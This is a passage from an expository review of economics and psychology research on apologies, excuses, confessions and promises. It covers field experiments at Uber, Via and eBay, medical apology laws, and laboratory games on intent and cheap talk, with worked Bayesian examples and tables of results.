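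One reason for the small effects may be that riders opened only about 30% of the emails. A coupon is also a discount, so people may ride more because it is cheaper, without thinking any better of Uber. To separate these effects, Halperin and colleagues used a concurrent experiment in which Uber sent $5 coupons at random times. Among riders who had a late trip that year, the random coupon did 8.3% worse for net spending than the coupon sent after a late trip. The comparison is imperfect because riders could use the random coupon several times within a week, which may itself have reduced net spending.

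*Frustration-Based Promotions* (Cohen, Fiszer and Kim, 2018) gives better support. It reports an independent experiment run at about the same time at Via, a company that specialises in shared rides. According to Halperin and colleagues' summary, a $5 credit after a bad ride raised net spending, but a credit at a random time had no significant effect, and neither did an apology without money. Via's customers responded to apologies for late pickups but not for late arrivals, perhaps because people who share a ride expect detours.

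Repeated apologies did worse. Some riders had a second or third late trip during the experiment, and Uber sent a further apology to a random half of them each time. The first apology with a coupon raised net spending by about 2%. The second had no significant effect, and the third reduced spending compared with riders who had also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Riders sent a third apology also took fewer trips, so subtracting the coupon's value doesn't explain the fall in spending. Halperin and colleagues interpret this as the effect of a broken promise, because customers who accept an apology expect better service and think worse of the company when they don't get it. The apology that promised improvement also had the worst long-run results in the table. Another possible explanation is that a third email reminds riders how often they have been late.

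The evidence for other parts of the theory is weaker. Apologies with coupons seemed to work best for Uber's newest customers, as the theory predicts, but apologies without coupons did not, and the estimates were imprecise. Apologies were least effective after moderately late trips. Halperin and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that customers blame extreme delays on weather or traffic. But they also assumed that good and bad companies' delays follow bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for bad companies, so a longer delay is always stronger evidence of a bad company. To get their prediction, they would have to add another assumption, such as rare storms that delay every company equally.

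Halperin and colleagues found no evidence of the trade-off between goodwill and competence. If an apology for a late airport trip amounted to admitting that Uber was bad at airport trips, riders should have taken fewer airport trips and more of other kinds. The researchers saw no such difference for airport, rush-hour, weekend or rainy trips, though they could not rule out a small one.

### Why words did better on eBay

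An earlier field experiment had the opposite result. In *The Power of Apology*, Abeler, Calaki and colleagues (2009) worked with a large seller on eBay's German site. At the time, buyer and seller could agree to withdraw a rating, which removed its effect on the seller's reputation. Sellers wanted negative ratings withdrawn because about 99% of eBay ratings were positive, and a seller who fell below 98% lost the site's "PowerSeller" certificate.

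Over six months, 632 customers gave the seller a neutral or negative rating. The seller emailed all of them, asking them to withdraw the rating. Each email was randomly assigned to include an apology, an offer of €2.50 or an offer of €5.

| Email | Customers who withdrew their rating |
|---|---|
| Apology | 44.8% |
| Offer of €2.50 | 19.3% |
| Offer of €5 | 22.9% |

For every 100 emails, the apology led customers to withdraw about 45 bad ratings and cost nothing. The €5 offer led them to withdraw about 23 and would have cost about €115 if the seller paid everyone who withdrew. When the seller offered money, customers were about 10 percentage points less likely to withdraw their rating for every additional €20 they had paid for the purchase. They seem to have compared the offer with what they had lost. After an apology, the price made no significant difference.

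The apology email also gave an excuse. In Abeler and colleagues' example, the seller blamed a late delivery on a manufacturer that had sent the wrong goods, and said it had no direct influence on the delay. The emails offering money contained neither an apology nor an explanation. The excuse may therefore account for some of the apology email's advantage, and researchers can test its effect separately in laboratory experiments. The experiment also had no group that received only the request, so it can't show whether the money helped or put people off.

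Halperin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative, for the difference between the eBay and Uber results. Customers give up almost nothing by changing a rating, whereas another ride costs money and risks another delay. The eBay seller also offered money in exchange for a favour, which may have looked like a bribe, while Uber gave its coupon unconditionally.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe point out that a victim's decision to forgive depends on the apologiser's sincerity and on what the victim stands to gain from the relationship and lose from another offence. If there is little to lose, an apology alone can be enough. This fits the eBay case, where a customer risked little by withdrawing a rating because they never had to buy from the seller again. Uber measured whether people came back, which is closer to Ben's decision to resume cooperation. Even so, riders who received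 a basic apology spent slightly more in the first week on the unadjusted figures, $45.86 against $45.42. An apology may create some goodwill that lasts long enough to change a rating but not to keep a customer.

The bribery explanation is harder to assess because the amounts offered also differed between the two experiments. Uber's coupon was worth nearly a third of an average ride, and the eBay seller offered between a tenth and a fifth of an average purchase. The seller could have tested the explanation directly by paying some customers whether or not they withdrew the rating, but it offered money only in return for a withdrawal.

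### Whether costlier apologies seem more sincere

Neither company asked its customers whether they believed the apology, but Ohtsubo and Watanabe asked Japanese students how sincere different apologies seemed. In one experiment, 60 students imagined that a friend had borrowed an electronic dictionary and returned it a week late. They rated the apology as more sincere if the friend also bought them lunch. The lunch might have put them in a better mood, so in another experiment 77 students read about friends who went to some trouble to apologise sooner, for example by changing a flight. The apology again seemed more sincere, even though the victim gained nothing from the extra effort.

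Cost had a similar effect in these two experiments and in the laboratory experiment with the 500-yen fee. Average ratings ranged from about 2.3 to 3.2 out of 5 for free apologies and from 3.2 to about 4 for costly ones. The gap was around one standard deviation in each experiment.

Hardship makes an apology seem more sincere only when the apologiser chooses it. In a follow-up, a friend waited for an hour outside the victim's workplace to apologise, and participants rated the apology 4.67 for sincerity on average. When a train accident had instead left the friend stranded at a station for an hour, the average was 3.41, no better than the 3.83 for an apology with no hardship. This makes it unlikely that victims were just pleased to see the offender suffer.

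People do not always forgive someone whose apology they believe. In another of the 2009 follow-ups, the friend could not have foreseen the harm. Apologies that involved a sacrifice still seemed more sincere, but they did not significantly increase forgiveness, which suggested that the sacrifice matters less once the victim knows the harm was an accident. Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) registered their predictions in advance and tested this with 790 employed adults. In one of their scenarios, a friend's text messages got the participant into trouble at work, and the friend either travelled for more than two hours to apologise that night or waited until they next met.

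The earlier pattern did not replicate. Costly apologies increased forgiveness whether the harm was clearly accidental, ambiguous or deliberate. But cost always affected perceived sincerity more, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.48, against 0.21 to 0.30 for forgiveness. Forgiveness also responded less to cost in a study across seven countries, among them Chile, Indonesia and the Netherlands, by Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues, *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*

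Most of this evidence comes from people imagining offences by friends, so it may not carry over to companies. If it does, a customer who receives a coupon could believe the company is sorry, because the coupon cost it money, and still book with a competitor.

### When the law makes an apology cheaper

Ho and Liu (2009), in *Does Sorry Work?*, note that doctors learn to avoid apologising after medical errors because apologies admit guilt and invite lawsuits. To encourage doctors to apologise, many US states have passed apology laws, which prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice trial. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, count 39 states and the District of Columbia with such laws. Legislators hoped that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue and more willing to settle.

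In Ho's theory, an apology is evidence of care if fear of a lawsuit deters careless doctors more than careful ones from apologising. Removing that fear, however, weakens the evidence. The figures below, invented to illustrate the size of the effect, assume that half of the doctors who harm a patient had taken proper care.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Careful doctors who apologise | 30% | 80% |
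| Careless doctors who apologise | 5% | 60% |
| Chance that a doctor who apologised was careful | 86% | 57% |
| Chance that a doctor who stayed silent was careful | 42% | 33% |

In theory, an apology law makes apologies more common and less convincing, and makes silence look worse. It can reduce lawsuits or increase them, depending on how much reassurance patients need. If patients sue only when they think the doctor was probably careless, the law reduces the share who sue from 82.5% to 30%, because many more of them receive an apology that is just good enough. If they need to be 80% sure that the doctor was careful, every patient sues after the law, because no apology is now that convincing.

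The evidence is also mixed. In *What's an Apology Worth?*, Ho and Liu used the passage of these laws to estimate that apologising to a patient reduces the average malpractice payout by $32,000. In the published version (2011), they found that apologies were most valuable in obstetrics and anaesthesia, and in cases involving infants.

McMichael and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion from the records of a large malpractice insurer. *Apology Not Accepted* (Commins, 2019) reports that these records covered 90% of the providers in a single specialty that includes both surgeons and nonsurgeons. McMichael and colleagues found that apology laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment for surgeons, but increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for nonsurgeons. In a separate *Lewis & Clark Law Review* article, McMichael also concluded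 that the laws do not achieve their goals.

Ho and Liu estimated that an apology saves $32,000 per case, whereas McMichael and colleagues estimated the effect of a law, which can't make doctors apologise. If a law led to an apology in only one additional case in ten, a saving of $32,000 each time would lower the average payout by $3,200, which would be hard to detect. The average payout can also fall while the number of claims rises. Suppose 10% of injured patients would claim without an apology and the average payout is $200,000. If apologies reduced each payout by $32,000 but raised the share who claim to 11.9%, the extra claims would cancel out the saving.

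This does not explain why nonsurgeons' payments went up. McMichael and colleagues point to asymmetric information, since a doctor may know about an error that the patient has not noticed. An apology reveals the error, and although the patient can't use the apology in court, they can still look for other evidence. Patients may be more likely to notice for themselves that an operation has gone wrong than that a doctor missed a diagnosis or chose the wrong drug, which would explain the difference between surgeons and nonsurgeons. Van Horn told Claims Journal (2019) that apologies fail to prevent claims because "people sue for money."

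If this explanation is right, apology laws remove only part of the risk a doctor takes by apologizing. Admitting a hidden error is still risky, so it could be good evidence of honesty, but a patient who believes the doctor is honest can still sue. Ho and Liu's results suggest that the balance between these two effects varies between branches of medicine, so results from one specialty at one insurer may not apply to others.

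## Excuses, confessions and amends in laboratory experiments

Patients, and researchers who study malpractice claims, rarely learn whether a doctor who apologised had been careless. In a laboratory, researchers can control whether a harm is accidental or deliberate, then observe what the person responsible says and how the victim responds.

Tazelaar, Van Lange and Ouwerkerk (2004), in *How to Cope With "Noise" in Social Dilemmas*, studied noise that made people look less cooperative than they meant to be. The noise reduced cooperation and made participants doubt that their partner meant well. Communication about the noise reduced both effects. In a second study, noise had these effects, and communication countered them, only among people with low trust. This fits Bayes' rule, because someone who expects others to cooperate starts with a low q and will tend to attribute an uncooperative act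 to an accident without being told. The researchers' analysis suggests that communication helped by improving participants' view of their partner's intentions and by making participants' own goals more cooperative.

*Coping with noise in social dilemmas* (Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues, 2017) found that noise harmed cooperation more between representatives of groups than between individuals. Participants who thought the other player meant well coped better with noise, and representatives were less likely to think so. Generosity kept up giving in Van Lange and colleagues' coin game, and it also protects trust. In two studies with a parcel-delivery game, *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations* (Klapwijk and Van Lange, 2009) found that noise reduced trust less when the partner was generous than when the partner played tit-for-tat.

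### What explanations, apologies and promises claim

If Ada tells Ben, "The key stuck," she is giving an explanation. It names a cause, and Ben may be able to check the key. If she says, "That was my fault, and I'm sorry," she is apologising, which means accepting blame, whether or not she names a cause. If she says, "I'll cooperate next round," she is making a promise, which Ben can test only if they play again. A player who defected on purpose could sincerely apologise or promise to do better, but could not truthfully say that the key had stuck.

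In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) define an apology as a statement that acknowledges both responsibility and regret, and a denial as one that declares the accusation untrue. Ada's explanation is a partial denial, because she admits defecting but denies that she intended to.

People often combine these elements. In *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) let participants who had harmed a partner write whatever they liked. A typical apology began "I am sorry. I thought the answer was…", which is also an explanation. Only about 5% of those who had caused harm explicitly called it unintentional.

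### When the victim can't tell whether the harm was deliberate

Fischbacher and Utikal's participants took turns in a donation game. Player A could give up 40 points so that player B received 120, and B could then do the same for A. To cooperate, a player had to answer an easy multiple-choice question correctly, such as one about the capital of Japan. If A answered correctly and B did not, A could not tell whether B had made a mistake or chosen a wrong answer on purpose. B could then send A a message, and A could deduct up to 100 points from B, paying 0.2 points for each point deducted. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and each point was worth one euro cent.

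The table covers the rounds in which A answered correctly and B did not. Its participants add up to 304, but the paper's text gives a total of 356.

| Treatment | Participants | B players who apologised | A players who punished silence | A players who punished an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78 | 41% | 65% | 48% |
| Messages cost 5 points | 74 | 30% | 79% | 58% |
| No messages | 52 | – | 52% | – |
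| No punishment | 50 | 9% | – | – |
| No quiz: B openly chooses | 50 | 10–15% | 57% | 71% |

In the baseline, victims punished apologisers less often than players who stayed silent, but about as often as they punished players who could not send a message. Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that apologising mainly helped players avoid the extra punishment for silence. Victims who punished despite an apology were no more lenient than other punishers. Messages that expressed only regret, or only admitted blame, had no significant effect, but players sent fewer than 20 of them in the quiz treatments.

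The quiz results also suggest that roughly three in eight of these harms were accidents. Participants answered 85% of such questions correctly when they had no reason to fail. In the baseline, 68% of B players answered correctly after A had done so, which suggests that about 80% were trying (0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68). Of every 100 B players, therefore, about 12 tried and failed, while about 20 deliberately answered wrong.

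Apologies became much rarer when A could not punish, and Fischbacher and Utikal infer that people apologise mainly to avoid punishment. But B players also cheated more in that treatment, answering correctly only 42% of the time, and the same calculation implies that only about one in eight harms was accidental. If honest players had apologised and cheats had stayed silent in both treatments, apologies would still have fallen steeply. *An instrumental perspective on apologizing in bargaining* (2012) gives more direct evidence of strategic apologies. Among offenders with low trust in others, the decision to apologise depended on whether the victim seemed willing to forgive.

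Without the quiz, every harm was plainly deliberate, and apologies seemed to backfire, though this result rests on very few cases. There were 44 such harms, and the reported percentages imply that victims punished five of about seven apologisers. In an analysis of this treatment alone, the gap in punishment between apologisers and others is 14 percentage points, with a standard error of 13. There is stronger evidence that apologies did worse here than in the quiz treatments. Fischbacher and Utikal also cite an experiment by Skarlicki, Folger and Gee in which one player proposed how to split some money and the other could accept or leave both with nothing. People accepted unfair offers less often when an apology came with them.

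In the quiz treatments, where the motive was hidden, B's most profitable strategy was to answer incorrectly and offer a false apology. When the motive was visible, defectors still saved 40 points by not cooperating, but victims deducted an average of 30 points from those who stayed silent and 45 from those who apologised, so only the silent defectors profited on average.

Apologies were no more convincing when sending a message cost 5 points, which Fischbacher and Utikal treat as evidence against the theory that costly apologies are more credible. However, the fee was only an eighth of what a cheat saved by defecting, so it was too low to deter cheats. In the agreement models, an apology had to cost more than cooperating would have.

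Even an apology with no material cost can carry some information if people dislike lying. In *I am sorry*, Utikal (2013) compared honest apologies with fake ones, which were less common, differed in wording and content, and were less likely to bring forgiveness. Even an honest apology seemed personally difficult for some people, so failing to apologize does not prove that a harm was deliberate.

### Confessing a harm that the victim may not discover

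In the quiz experiment, victims always knew that they had lost out. The experiment in *A fault confessed is half redressed* (Utikal, 2012) varied whether victims learned of a failure from the responsible player's confession or through random detection. Victims were less likely to punish failures that the other player had confessed. But players were much more likely to confess when victims could not punish them.

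The threat of punishment therefore made confessions rarer, although it had made apologies more common in the quiz experiment. An apology may reduce the punishment for harm the victim already knows about, whereas a confession can bring punishment for harm the victim would never have noticed. Suppose that confessing lowers the chance of punishment for known harm from 65% to 48%, as apologising did in the quiz baseline. Confessing then reduces the overall risk of punishment only if the chance that the victim would otherwise have found out is above 0.48/0.65, or about 74%.

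Sznycer and colleagues (2015), in *Regulatory adaptations for delivering information*, found a similar pattern in real-life offences and experiments. People were more willing to confess if the victim was likely to find out anyway, if the offence had done the victim little harm, or if they themselves had gained a lot from it. A large gain makes an offence less insulting, because someone who costs a friend $10 to gain $20 seems to care more about the friend than someone who does so to gain $1. Offenders are therefore often most willing to confess when the victim benefits least from knowing.

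### Faults of competence and faults of integrity

Kim and colleagues tested whether the best response to an accusation depends on the kind of fault. They asked 200 students to act as managers hiring an accountant and showed them a video of a job interview. The interviewer had heard that the applicant once understated a client's capital gains on a tax return. Some participants heard that she had not known the rules well enough, while others heard that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

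Participants trusted her more after an apology than after a denial if the accusation concerned her competence, and more after a denial if it concerned her integrity. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation of incompetence alone lowered ratings of her competence by about 2.4 standard deviations of the individual changes, and the accusation of dishonesty alone lowered ratings of her integrity by about 1.9.

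Kim and colleagues explain the difference by what people infer from a single act. Competent people sometimes perform badly, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. But people assume that an honest person would not cheat in any situation, so they treat one dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty.

Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. Suppose a manager is initially 90% sure that the applicant is competent and 90% sure that she is honest. All the figures in this example are invented.

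| | Competence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good accountant would do this | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance that a bad accountant would do this | 40% | 20% |
| Manager's confidence after an admission | 69% | 18% |
| Manager's confidence after a denial that has a 50% chance of being true | 80% | 54% |

When the applicant admits the act, confidence in her competence falls by about 10 percentage points, but confidence in her integrity falls by about 36. Her regret and her promise to do better must offset this loss, which is much easier for competence.

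A denial is also risky because evidence of guilt may emerge later. Kim and colleagues found that apologies repaired trust better than denials in that case, and that denials did better when evidence of innocence emerged.

Ada can't deny that she defected, because Ben saw it. But if he believes she pressed the wrong key, he will treat the defection as a lapse of competence, for which an apology should help. Fischbacher and Utikal's results fit this account, since apologies helped when B might not have known the answer but not when B had openly chosen to keep the points. However, the managers in Kim and colleagues' study judged an actor on video and had no money at stake.

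### Amends after repeated defections

*When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002) tested the effects of words and amends in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 225 students. If both players cooperated in a round, each earned 3.6 points, and if both defected, each earned 0.03. If only one defected, that player earned 4 points and the other earned nothing. Each point added a percentage point to the chance of winning $10. Participants thought they were playing with another student, but their partner was a computer program.

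After 5 or 15 rounds, the program defected twice. Participants then received either an excuse that the experimenter had taken the wrong card or an admission that the partner had been trying to do a little better. The program defected at least four more times before sending an apology and a proposal to resume cooperation. Some participants received only these words. Others were also offered penance, in which the partner would cooperate for one or two rounds while the participant defected. Another group could name their own terms.

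The experimenter then announced that five rounds remained. Purely self-interested players should defect in all five, because nobody can retaliate after the last one. Bottom and colleagues therefore treated cooperation in these rounds as a strict test of repair. The figures for the "What will it take" offer include both participants who named terms and those who did not.

| Offer | Participants | Cooperative choices in the last five rounds | Cooperated in the final round |
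|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 50 | 2.16 | 24% |
| One round of penance | 44 | 3.50 | 36% |
| Two rounds of penance | 47 | 3.32 | 47% |
| "What will it take for you to cooperate again?" | 43 | 1.88 | 28% |
| "What can I do to get you to cooperate again?" | 40 | 3.85 | 53% |

A fixed offer of penance raised cooperation by more than one round in five, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and one round of penance worked about as well as two. The amends can't have worked by making up the loss, because each participant had lost more than 21 points over at least six rounds of defection, and a round of penance gave them only 0.4 points more than ordinary cooperation. The partner, however, gave up 3.6 points in a round of penance, nine times what a player gains by defecting for one round against a cooperator.

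The success of the open offer depended on its wording. Of the 43 participants who were asked what it would take, 26 did not request any penance. Bottom and colleagues suspected that this question put the burden of repair on the victim, so they recruited 40 more participants and asked them what the partner could do. The new group requested an average of only 1.45 rounds of penance, and all 40 cooperated at least once in the last five rounds, compared with 24 of the original 43. Because the researchers recruited this group later, the comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

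Every participant received an apology, so the experiment can't show how much the words alone achieved. Bottom and colleagues point out that 24% of those who received only words cooperated in the final round, although theory predicts that none would. But some of them might have cooperated without an apology.

The excuse did no better overall than the admission. Among participants who received an open offer, its effect depended on how long the pair had cooperated. After 5 rounds of cooperation, those who received the excuse cooperated in an average of 2.32 of the last five rounds, compared with 3.60 for the admission. After 15 rounds, the excuse did better, by 3.20 to 2.48, though the difference was not significant. Thirteen participants in the longer games accused their partner of lying, compared with 3 in the shorter ones, even though a long record of cooperation makes an accident more plausible.

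The program's later behaviour also undermined its excuse. A player who had defected by accident would normally go back to cooperating, but the program defected several more times and sent messages saying that it was protecting itself.

### Promises and the next encounter

A promise gives the victim something to check in the next encounter. In *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, Schniter, Sheremeta and Sznycer (2013) studied promises in two trust games. Trustees promised how much they would return, investors decided whether to invest, and trustees then decided how much to return. In the first game, investors distrusted 16.6% of trustees, and 18.8% of those they trusted broke their promises. The researchers then announced an unexpected second game and let trustees send a message before it began.

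Promise-breakers used this message to apologise and offer better terms than before. Investments paid off on average in both games, and Schniter and colleagues take this as evidence that cheap signals can support profitable exchange. That average includes trustees who had always kept their word, so it doesn't show that giving a promise-breaker another chance was profitable.

In *Predictable and Predictive Emotions* (2014), Schniter and Sheremeta found that players' emotions after the first game predicted who would apologise and who would trust again. This lends some support to Rosenstock and O'Connor's idea that guilt can help make apologies credible. But Schniter and Sheremeta note that partners can use false signals to regain trust and then exploit it.

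An apology alone seems less likely to be enough when the same people keep dealing with each other. According to Fischbacher and Utikal's summary, *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) found that an apology helped trust recover in a repeated trust game only when it came with a promise to behave better. *The impact of apologies and promises on post‐violation trust* (Tomlinson, 2012) varied apologies and promises separately in a trust game and found that the effect of each depended on whether the other was present. By contrast, Schweitzer and colleagues report that Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan (1999) restored cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with both apologies and offers of penance.

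The victims in the quiz experiment never met the same partner again, so they only had to decide whether past behaviour deserved punishment. Ben also has to decide whether to risk another round with Ada. An apology may convince him that she regrets the defection without convincing him that she will cooperate next time. This could explain why an apology alone reduced punishment in the quiz compared with silence, whereas promises and penance mattered more in repeated games.

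A false excuse is also riskier in repeated play, because the partner's later moves may expose it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's account of an experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, trust recovered more slowly and less completely when the other player had also deceived the victim. A player who defects deliberately and blames an accident therefore risks more lasting damage to trust than the defection alone would cause. Ada takes a smaller risk by telling the truth, though another slip in the next round could make her look like a liar.

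## Saying "I meant to cooperate" when words cost nothing

Most of these experiments mixed excuses with apologies, promises or offers of amends. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) tested only claims about intent. In every round, players could say which move they had meant to make, at no cost, and their partners could not check whether it was true.

The 312 participants, at the University of Nottingham, played repeated donation games that continued after each round with probability 7/8 and so lasted eight rounds on average. As in Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's earlier experiment, the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8 and told only the player whose move it had reversed. Participants changed partners after each game and played between 8 and 20 games in a session.

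About half of the participants also had to send a message with each move. The experiment used neutral letters for the moves, so the two messages amounted to "I chose C" and "I chose D". Players chose the message and the move together, before knowing whether the computer would reverse the move, and their partners saw the message next to the actual move. An honest cooperator sends "I chose C" in every round, so the message serves as an excuse only when the computer has changed the move to a defection.

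Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2016) list the payoffs in an earlier draft, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*. Cooperating always cost 2 points and gave the partner 4 points in the "high" treatment and 3 in the "low" one, so the benefit-to-cost ratios were 2 and 1.5.

### Why theory predicts no gain

At the end of each round, both players have seen the same two moves and the same two messages, and the record of these is the public history. A player uses a public strategy if they base every choice on this record alone and ignore private knowledge, such as their own past intentions. In *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient*, Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007) define a perfect public equilibrium as one in which all players use public strategies and, after any public history, no player could do better by switching strategies while the others keep theirs.

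Free messages do not enlarge the set of these equilibria, a result for which Arechar and colleagues cite Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. The reasoning is simplest when nobody randomises. Suppose that in some equilibrium Ada cooperates and says "I chose C", and Ben punishes defections less when they come with this message. If we then remove the messages, Ben can respond to each of her moves as if she had said "I chose C". Ada is no more tempted to defect than before, because she could already defect and say "I chose C". Any cooperation the pair achieved with messages is therefore possible without them.

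Ada has nothing else to tell Ben. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) point out that players who already see the same signals have no use for truthful reports of them. (Reports can matter when each side sees something different.)

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether to believe a free message about intentions. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to act on it once the listener believes it. "I chose C" fails the first test because Ada would want Ben to believe it even if she had defected deliberately. The second test applies to the plan it implies, which is to go on cooperating. Whether Ada has a reason to follow that plan depends on the payoffs.

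A pair of grim players shows how. Let g = c/(b − c), which measures the gain from defecting on a cooperator against the gain from mutual cooperation, and let e be the error rate. While both players mean to cooperate, they get through a round without a visible defection with probability (1 − e)². If one of them defects on purpose, the round looks clean only when the computer reverses that move and not the other, which has probability e(1 − e). Bao and colleagues' condition for cooperation between grim players is then

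ω ≥ g / [(1 + g)(1 − e)² − e(1 − e)],

where ω is the continuation probability. If players could see each other's intentions, the condition would be only ω ≥ g/(1 + g), as Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) note in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*.

| | High treatment | Low treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and cost | 4 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| g | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest ω at which grim players cooperate | 0.70 | 0.91 |
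| Lowest ω if they could see intentions | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The actual ω was 0.875, so Grim players could sustain cooperation in the high treatment without messages. In the low treatment, they could do so only if they knew each other's intentions, so honest messages could have made the most difference there. If everyone told the truth and expected others to do the same, "I chose C" would be as informative as seeing the intended move.

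Cooperation was risky even in the high treatment. By the same calculation, a grim player there earns more than a constant defector only if at least 57% of the other players are also grim, so someone who expects half of them to be grim would expect to earn more by always defecting.

### What happened to cooperation

The table gives the share of rounds in which participants meant to cooperate, before any reversal. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if messages had no effect.

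| | Without messages | With messages | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High treatment, first round | 47% | 60% | 0.044 |
| High treatment, all rounds | 33% | 44% | 0.012 |
| Low treatment, first round | 39% | 28% | 0.063 |
| Low treatment, all rounds | 25% | 21% | 0.313 |

Messages raised cooperation by a third in the high treatment, contrary to the theory. The abstract's claim that communication "reduces overall cooperation" in the low treatment is too strong. The drop from 25% to 21% could easily be chance, and the case for harm depends on borderline evidence from the first round.

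Even with messages, cooperation in the high treatment stayed below the 49% that Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had recorded without messages at the same ratio. Arechar and colleagues attributed the difference to the participants, who came from Nottingham instead of Harvard, or to the lengths of the games.

### How much the excuse was worth as evidence

Participants told the truth about their intentions in 78% of rounds in the high treatment and 68% in the low one.

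| Intended move and message | High treatment | Low treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated and said so | 44% | 20% |
| Defected and admitted it | 34% | 48% |
| Defected and said "I chose C" | about 22% | about 32% |

Participants almost never claimed to have defected when they had cooperated. In the high treatment, 92% of participants lied at least once, as did 98% in the low treatment, but more than half in each lied in no more than 30% of their rounds.

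These shares give the probability that an excuse was true. In the high treatment, the computer turned an eighth of the honest cooperators' moves into defections, which is 5.5% of all moves. It left seven-eighths of the liars' defections unchanged, which is about 19.3% of all moves. Ben sees a defection labelled "I chose C" about 24.8% of the time, and 5.5/24.8, or 22%, of those defections are accidents. The same calculation for the low treatment gives 2.5/(2.5 + 28), or 8%. Arechar and colleagues counted 24% and 8% in the actual rounds. The small gap in the high treatment comes from rounding and from chance in which moves the computer reversed.

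Most excuses were false, but they were still informative. Before taking messages into account, a defection had about a 10% chance of being an accident in the high treatment and 3% in the low one. When the defector said "I chose C", those chances rose to 22% and 8%. The message multiplied the odds of an accident by about 2.5 in both treatments, because nearly everyone who meant to cooperate sent it, compared with about 40% of deliberate defectors.

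So defectors were equally honest in the two treatments, and the excuse was equally good evidence in both. It was more believable in the high treatment only because more people were trying to cooperate. The excuse was more likely to be true than false only if no more than 11% of deliberate defectors used it in the high treatment, and no more than 4% in the low one.

Participants lied most often about their first defection in a game, when a lie could do the most damage. They admitted to it only 45% of the time in the high treatment and 49% in the low one. They were more honest about later defections, mainly those they made after their partner had openly defected. Arechar and colleagues suggest that people punishing a partner want the partner to know it, or that people dislike lying and stop once there is no trust left to exploit.

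### An excuse that works once

The message is free, so a defector can send it in every round. The next table shows how often participants meant to cooperate after different pairs of rounds. "Cooperated" means the partner's move came out as cooperation and the partner sent the message "I chose C".

| Partner's last two rounds | High treatment | Low treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, then defected with "I chose C" | 52% | 31% |
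| Cooperated, then defected with "I chose D" | 29% | 14% |
| Defected twice, with "I chose C" both times | 16% | 7% |

After a round of cooperation, the excuse raised forgiveness by 23 percentage points in the high treatment and 17 in the low one. The gap is large, but partners chose their own messages, so the histories being compared may also differ in earlier rounds. An excuse that followed another excuse led to less forgiveness than an open admission that followed cooperation.

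The first excuse benefited a deliberate defector but did not remove all the consequences of defecting. A 23 percentage point increase in the chance of forgiveness adds about 0.6 points to the defector's expected benefit in the next round in the high treatment and about 0.3 in the low treatment, allowing for errors and for the chance that the game ends. The defection itself gains 1.5 points in either treatment.

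Bayes' rule explains why a second excuse should fail. Arechar and colleagues estimated which strategies best fitted the participants' choices. In the high treatment, 6% of participants always defected and always said "I chose C", while 72% used strategies that started by cooperating and retaliated only after some provocation. So among players who open with "I chose C", would-be cooperators outnumber constant liars by 12 to 1. In the low treatment, the shares are 20% constant liars and 40% would-be cooperators, a ratio of only 2 to 1.

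At an error rate of 1/8, each excused defection divides the odds that the partner is a would-be cooperator by 7, and each cooperative move multiplies them by 7, so one of each leaves the odds unchanged. Two excused defections in a row lower the chance that the partner is a would-be cooperator from 92% to 20% in the high treatment and from 67% to 4% in the low treatment.

After one excuse, participants forgave less often than these beliefs would seem to justify. The calculation assumes that would-be cooperators never defect on purpose, but they do when they retaliate. Also, not every participant paid attention to messages. When a partner's last message and last move conflicted, participants' next move matched the message only 34% of the time.

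The most common strategy in the high treatment, at 30%, treated excuses much as the calculation implies it should. It punished an admitted defection at once but punished excused defections only after two in a row. These estimates are approximate because the five strategies that Arechar and colleagues kept from 1,713 candidates failed to match 26% of choices in the high treatment and 30% in the low one.

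This suspicion hurts honest players. Even if Ada always means to cooperate, she has roughly a 10% chance of two accidents in a row in an eight-round game, which would make her look like a constant liar.

### Why talk helped in one treatment only

Arechar and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. In the high treatment, cooperating could be worthwhile, but only for players who expected enough others to cooperate too. Mostly honest messages led partners to forgive more accidents, which made cooperation more rewarding and people more willing to take the initial risk. In the low treatment, no reasonably simple equilibrium supported cooperation. Ben had no reason to think that Ada would want to cooperate, so her claim that she had meant to was not credible. This is close to Farrell and Rabin's second test. Farrell and Rabin expected free talk to help players reach a better equilibrium even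 when it fails their first test, and noted that antitrust law treats talk about prices between competitors as if it helps them do this.

The earnings support this account, though not strongly. In the high treatment, cooperative strategies earned an average of 0.91 points a round with messages and non-cooperative ones earned 0.84, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 without messages. First-round cooperation also rose from 47% to 60%, passing the 57% that a grim player needs. That threshold is only a rough guide, because most cooperators used more forgiving strategies than grim.

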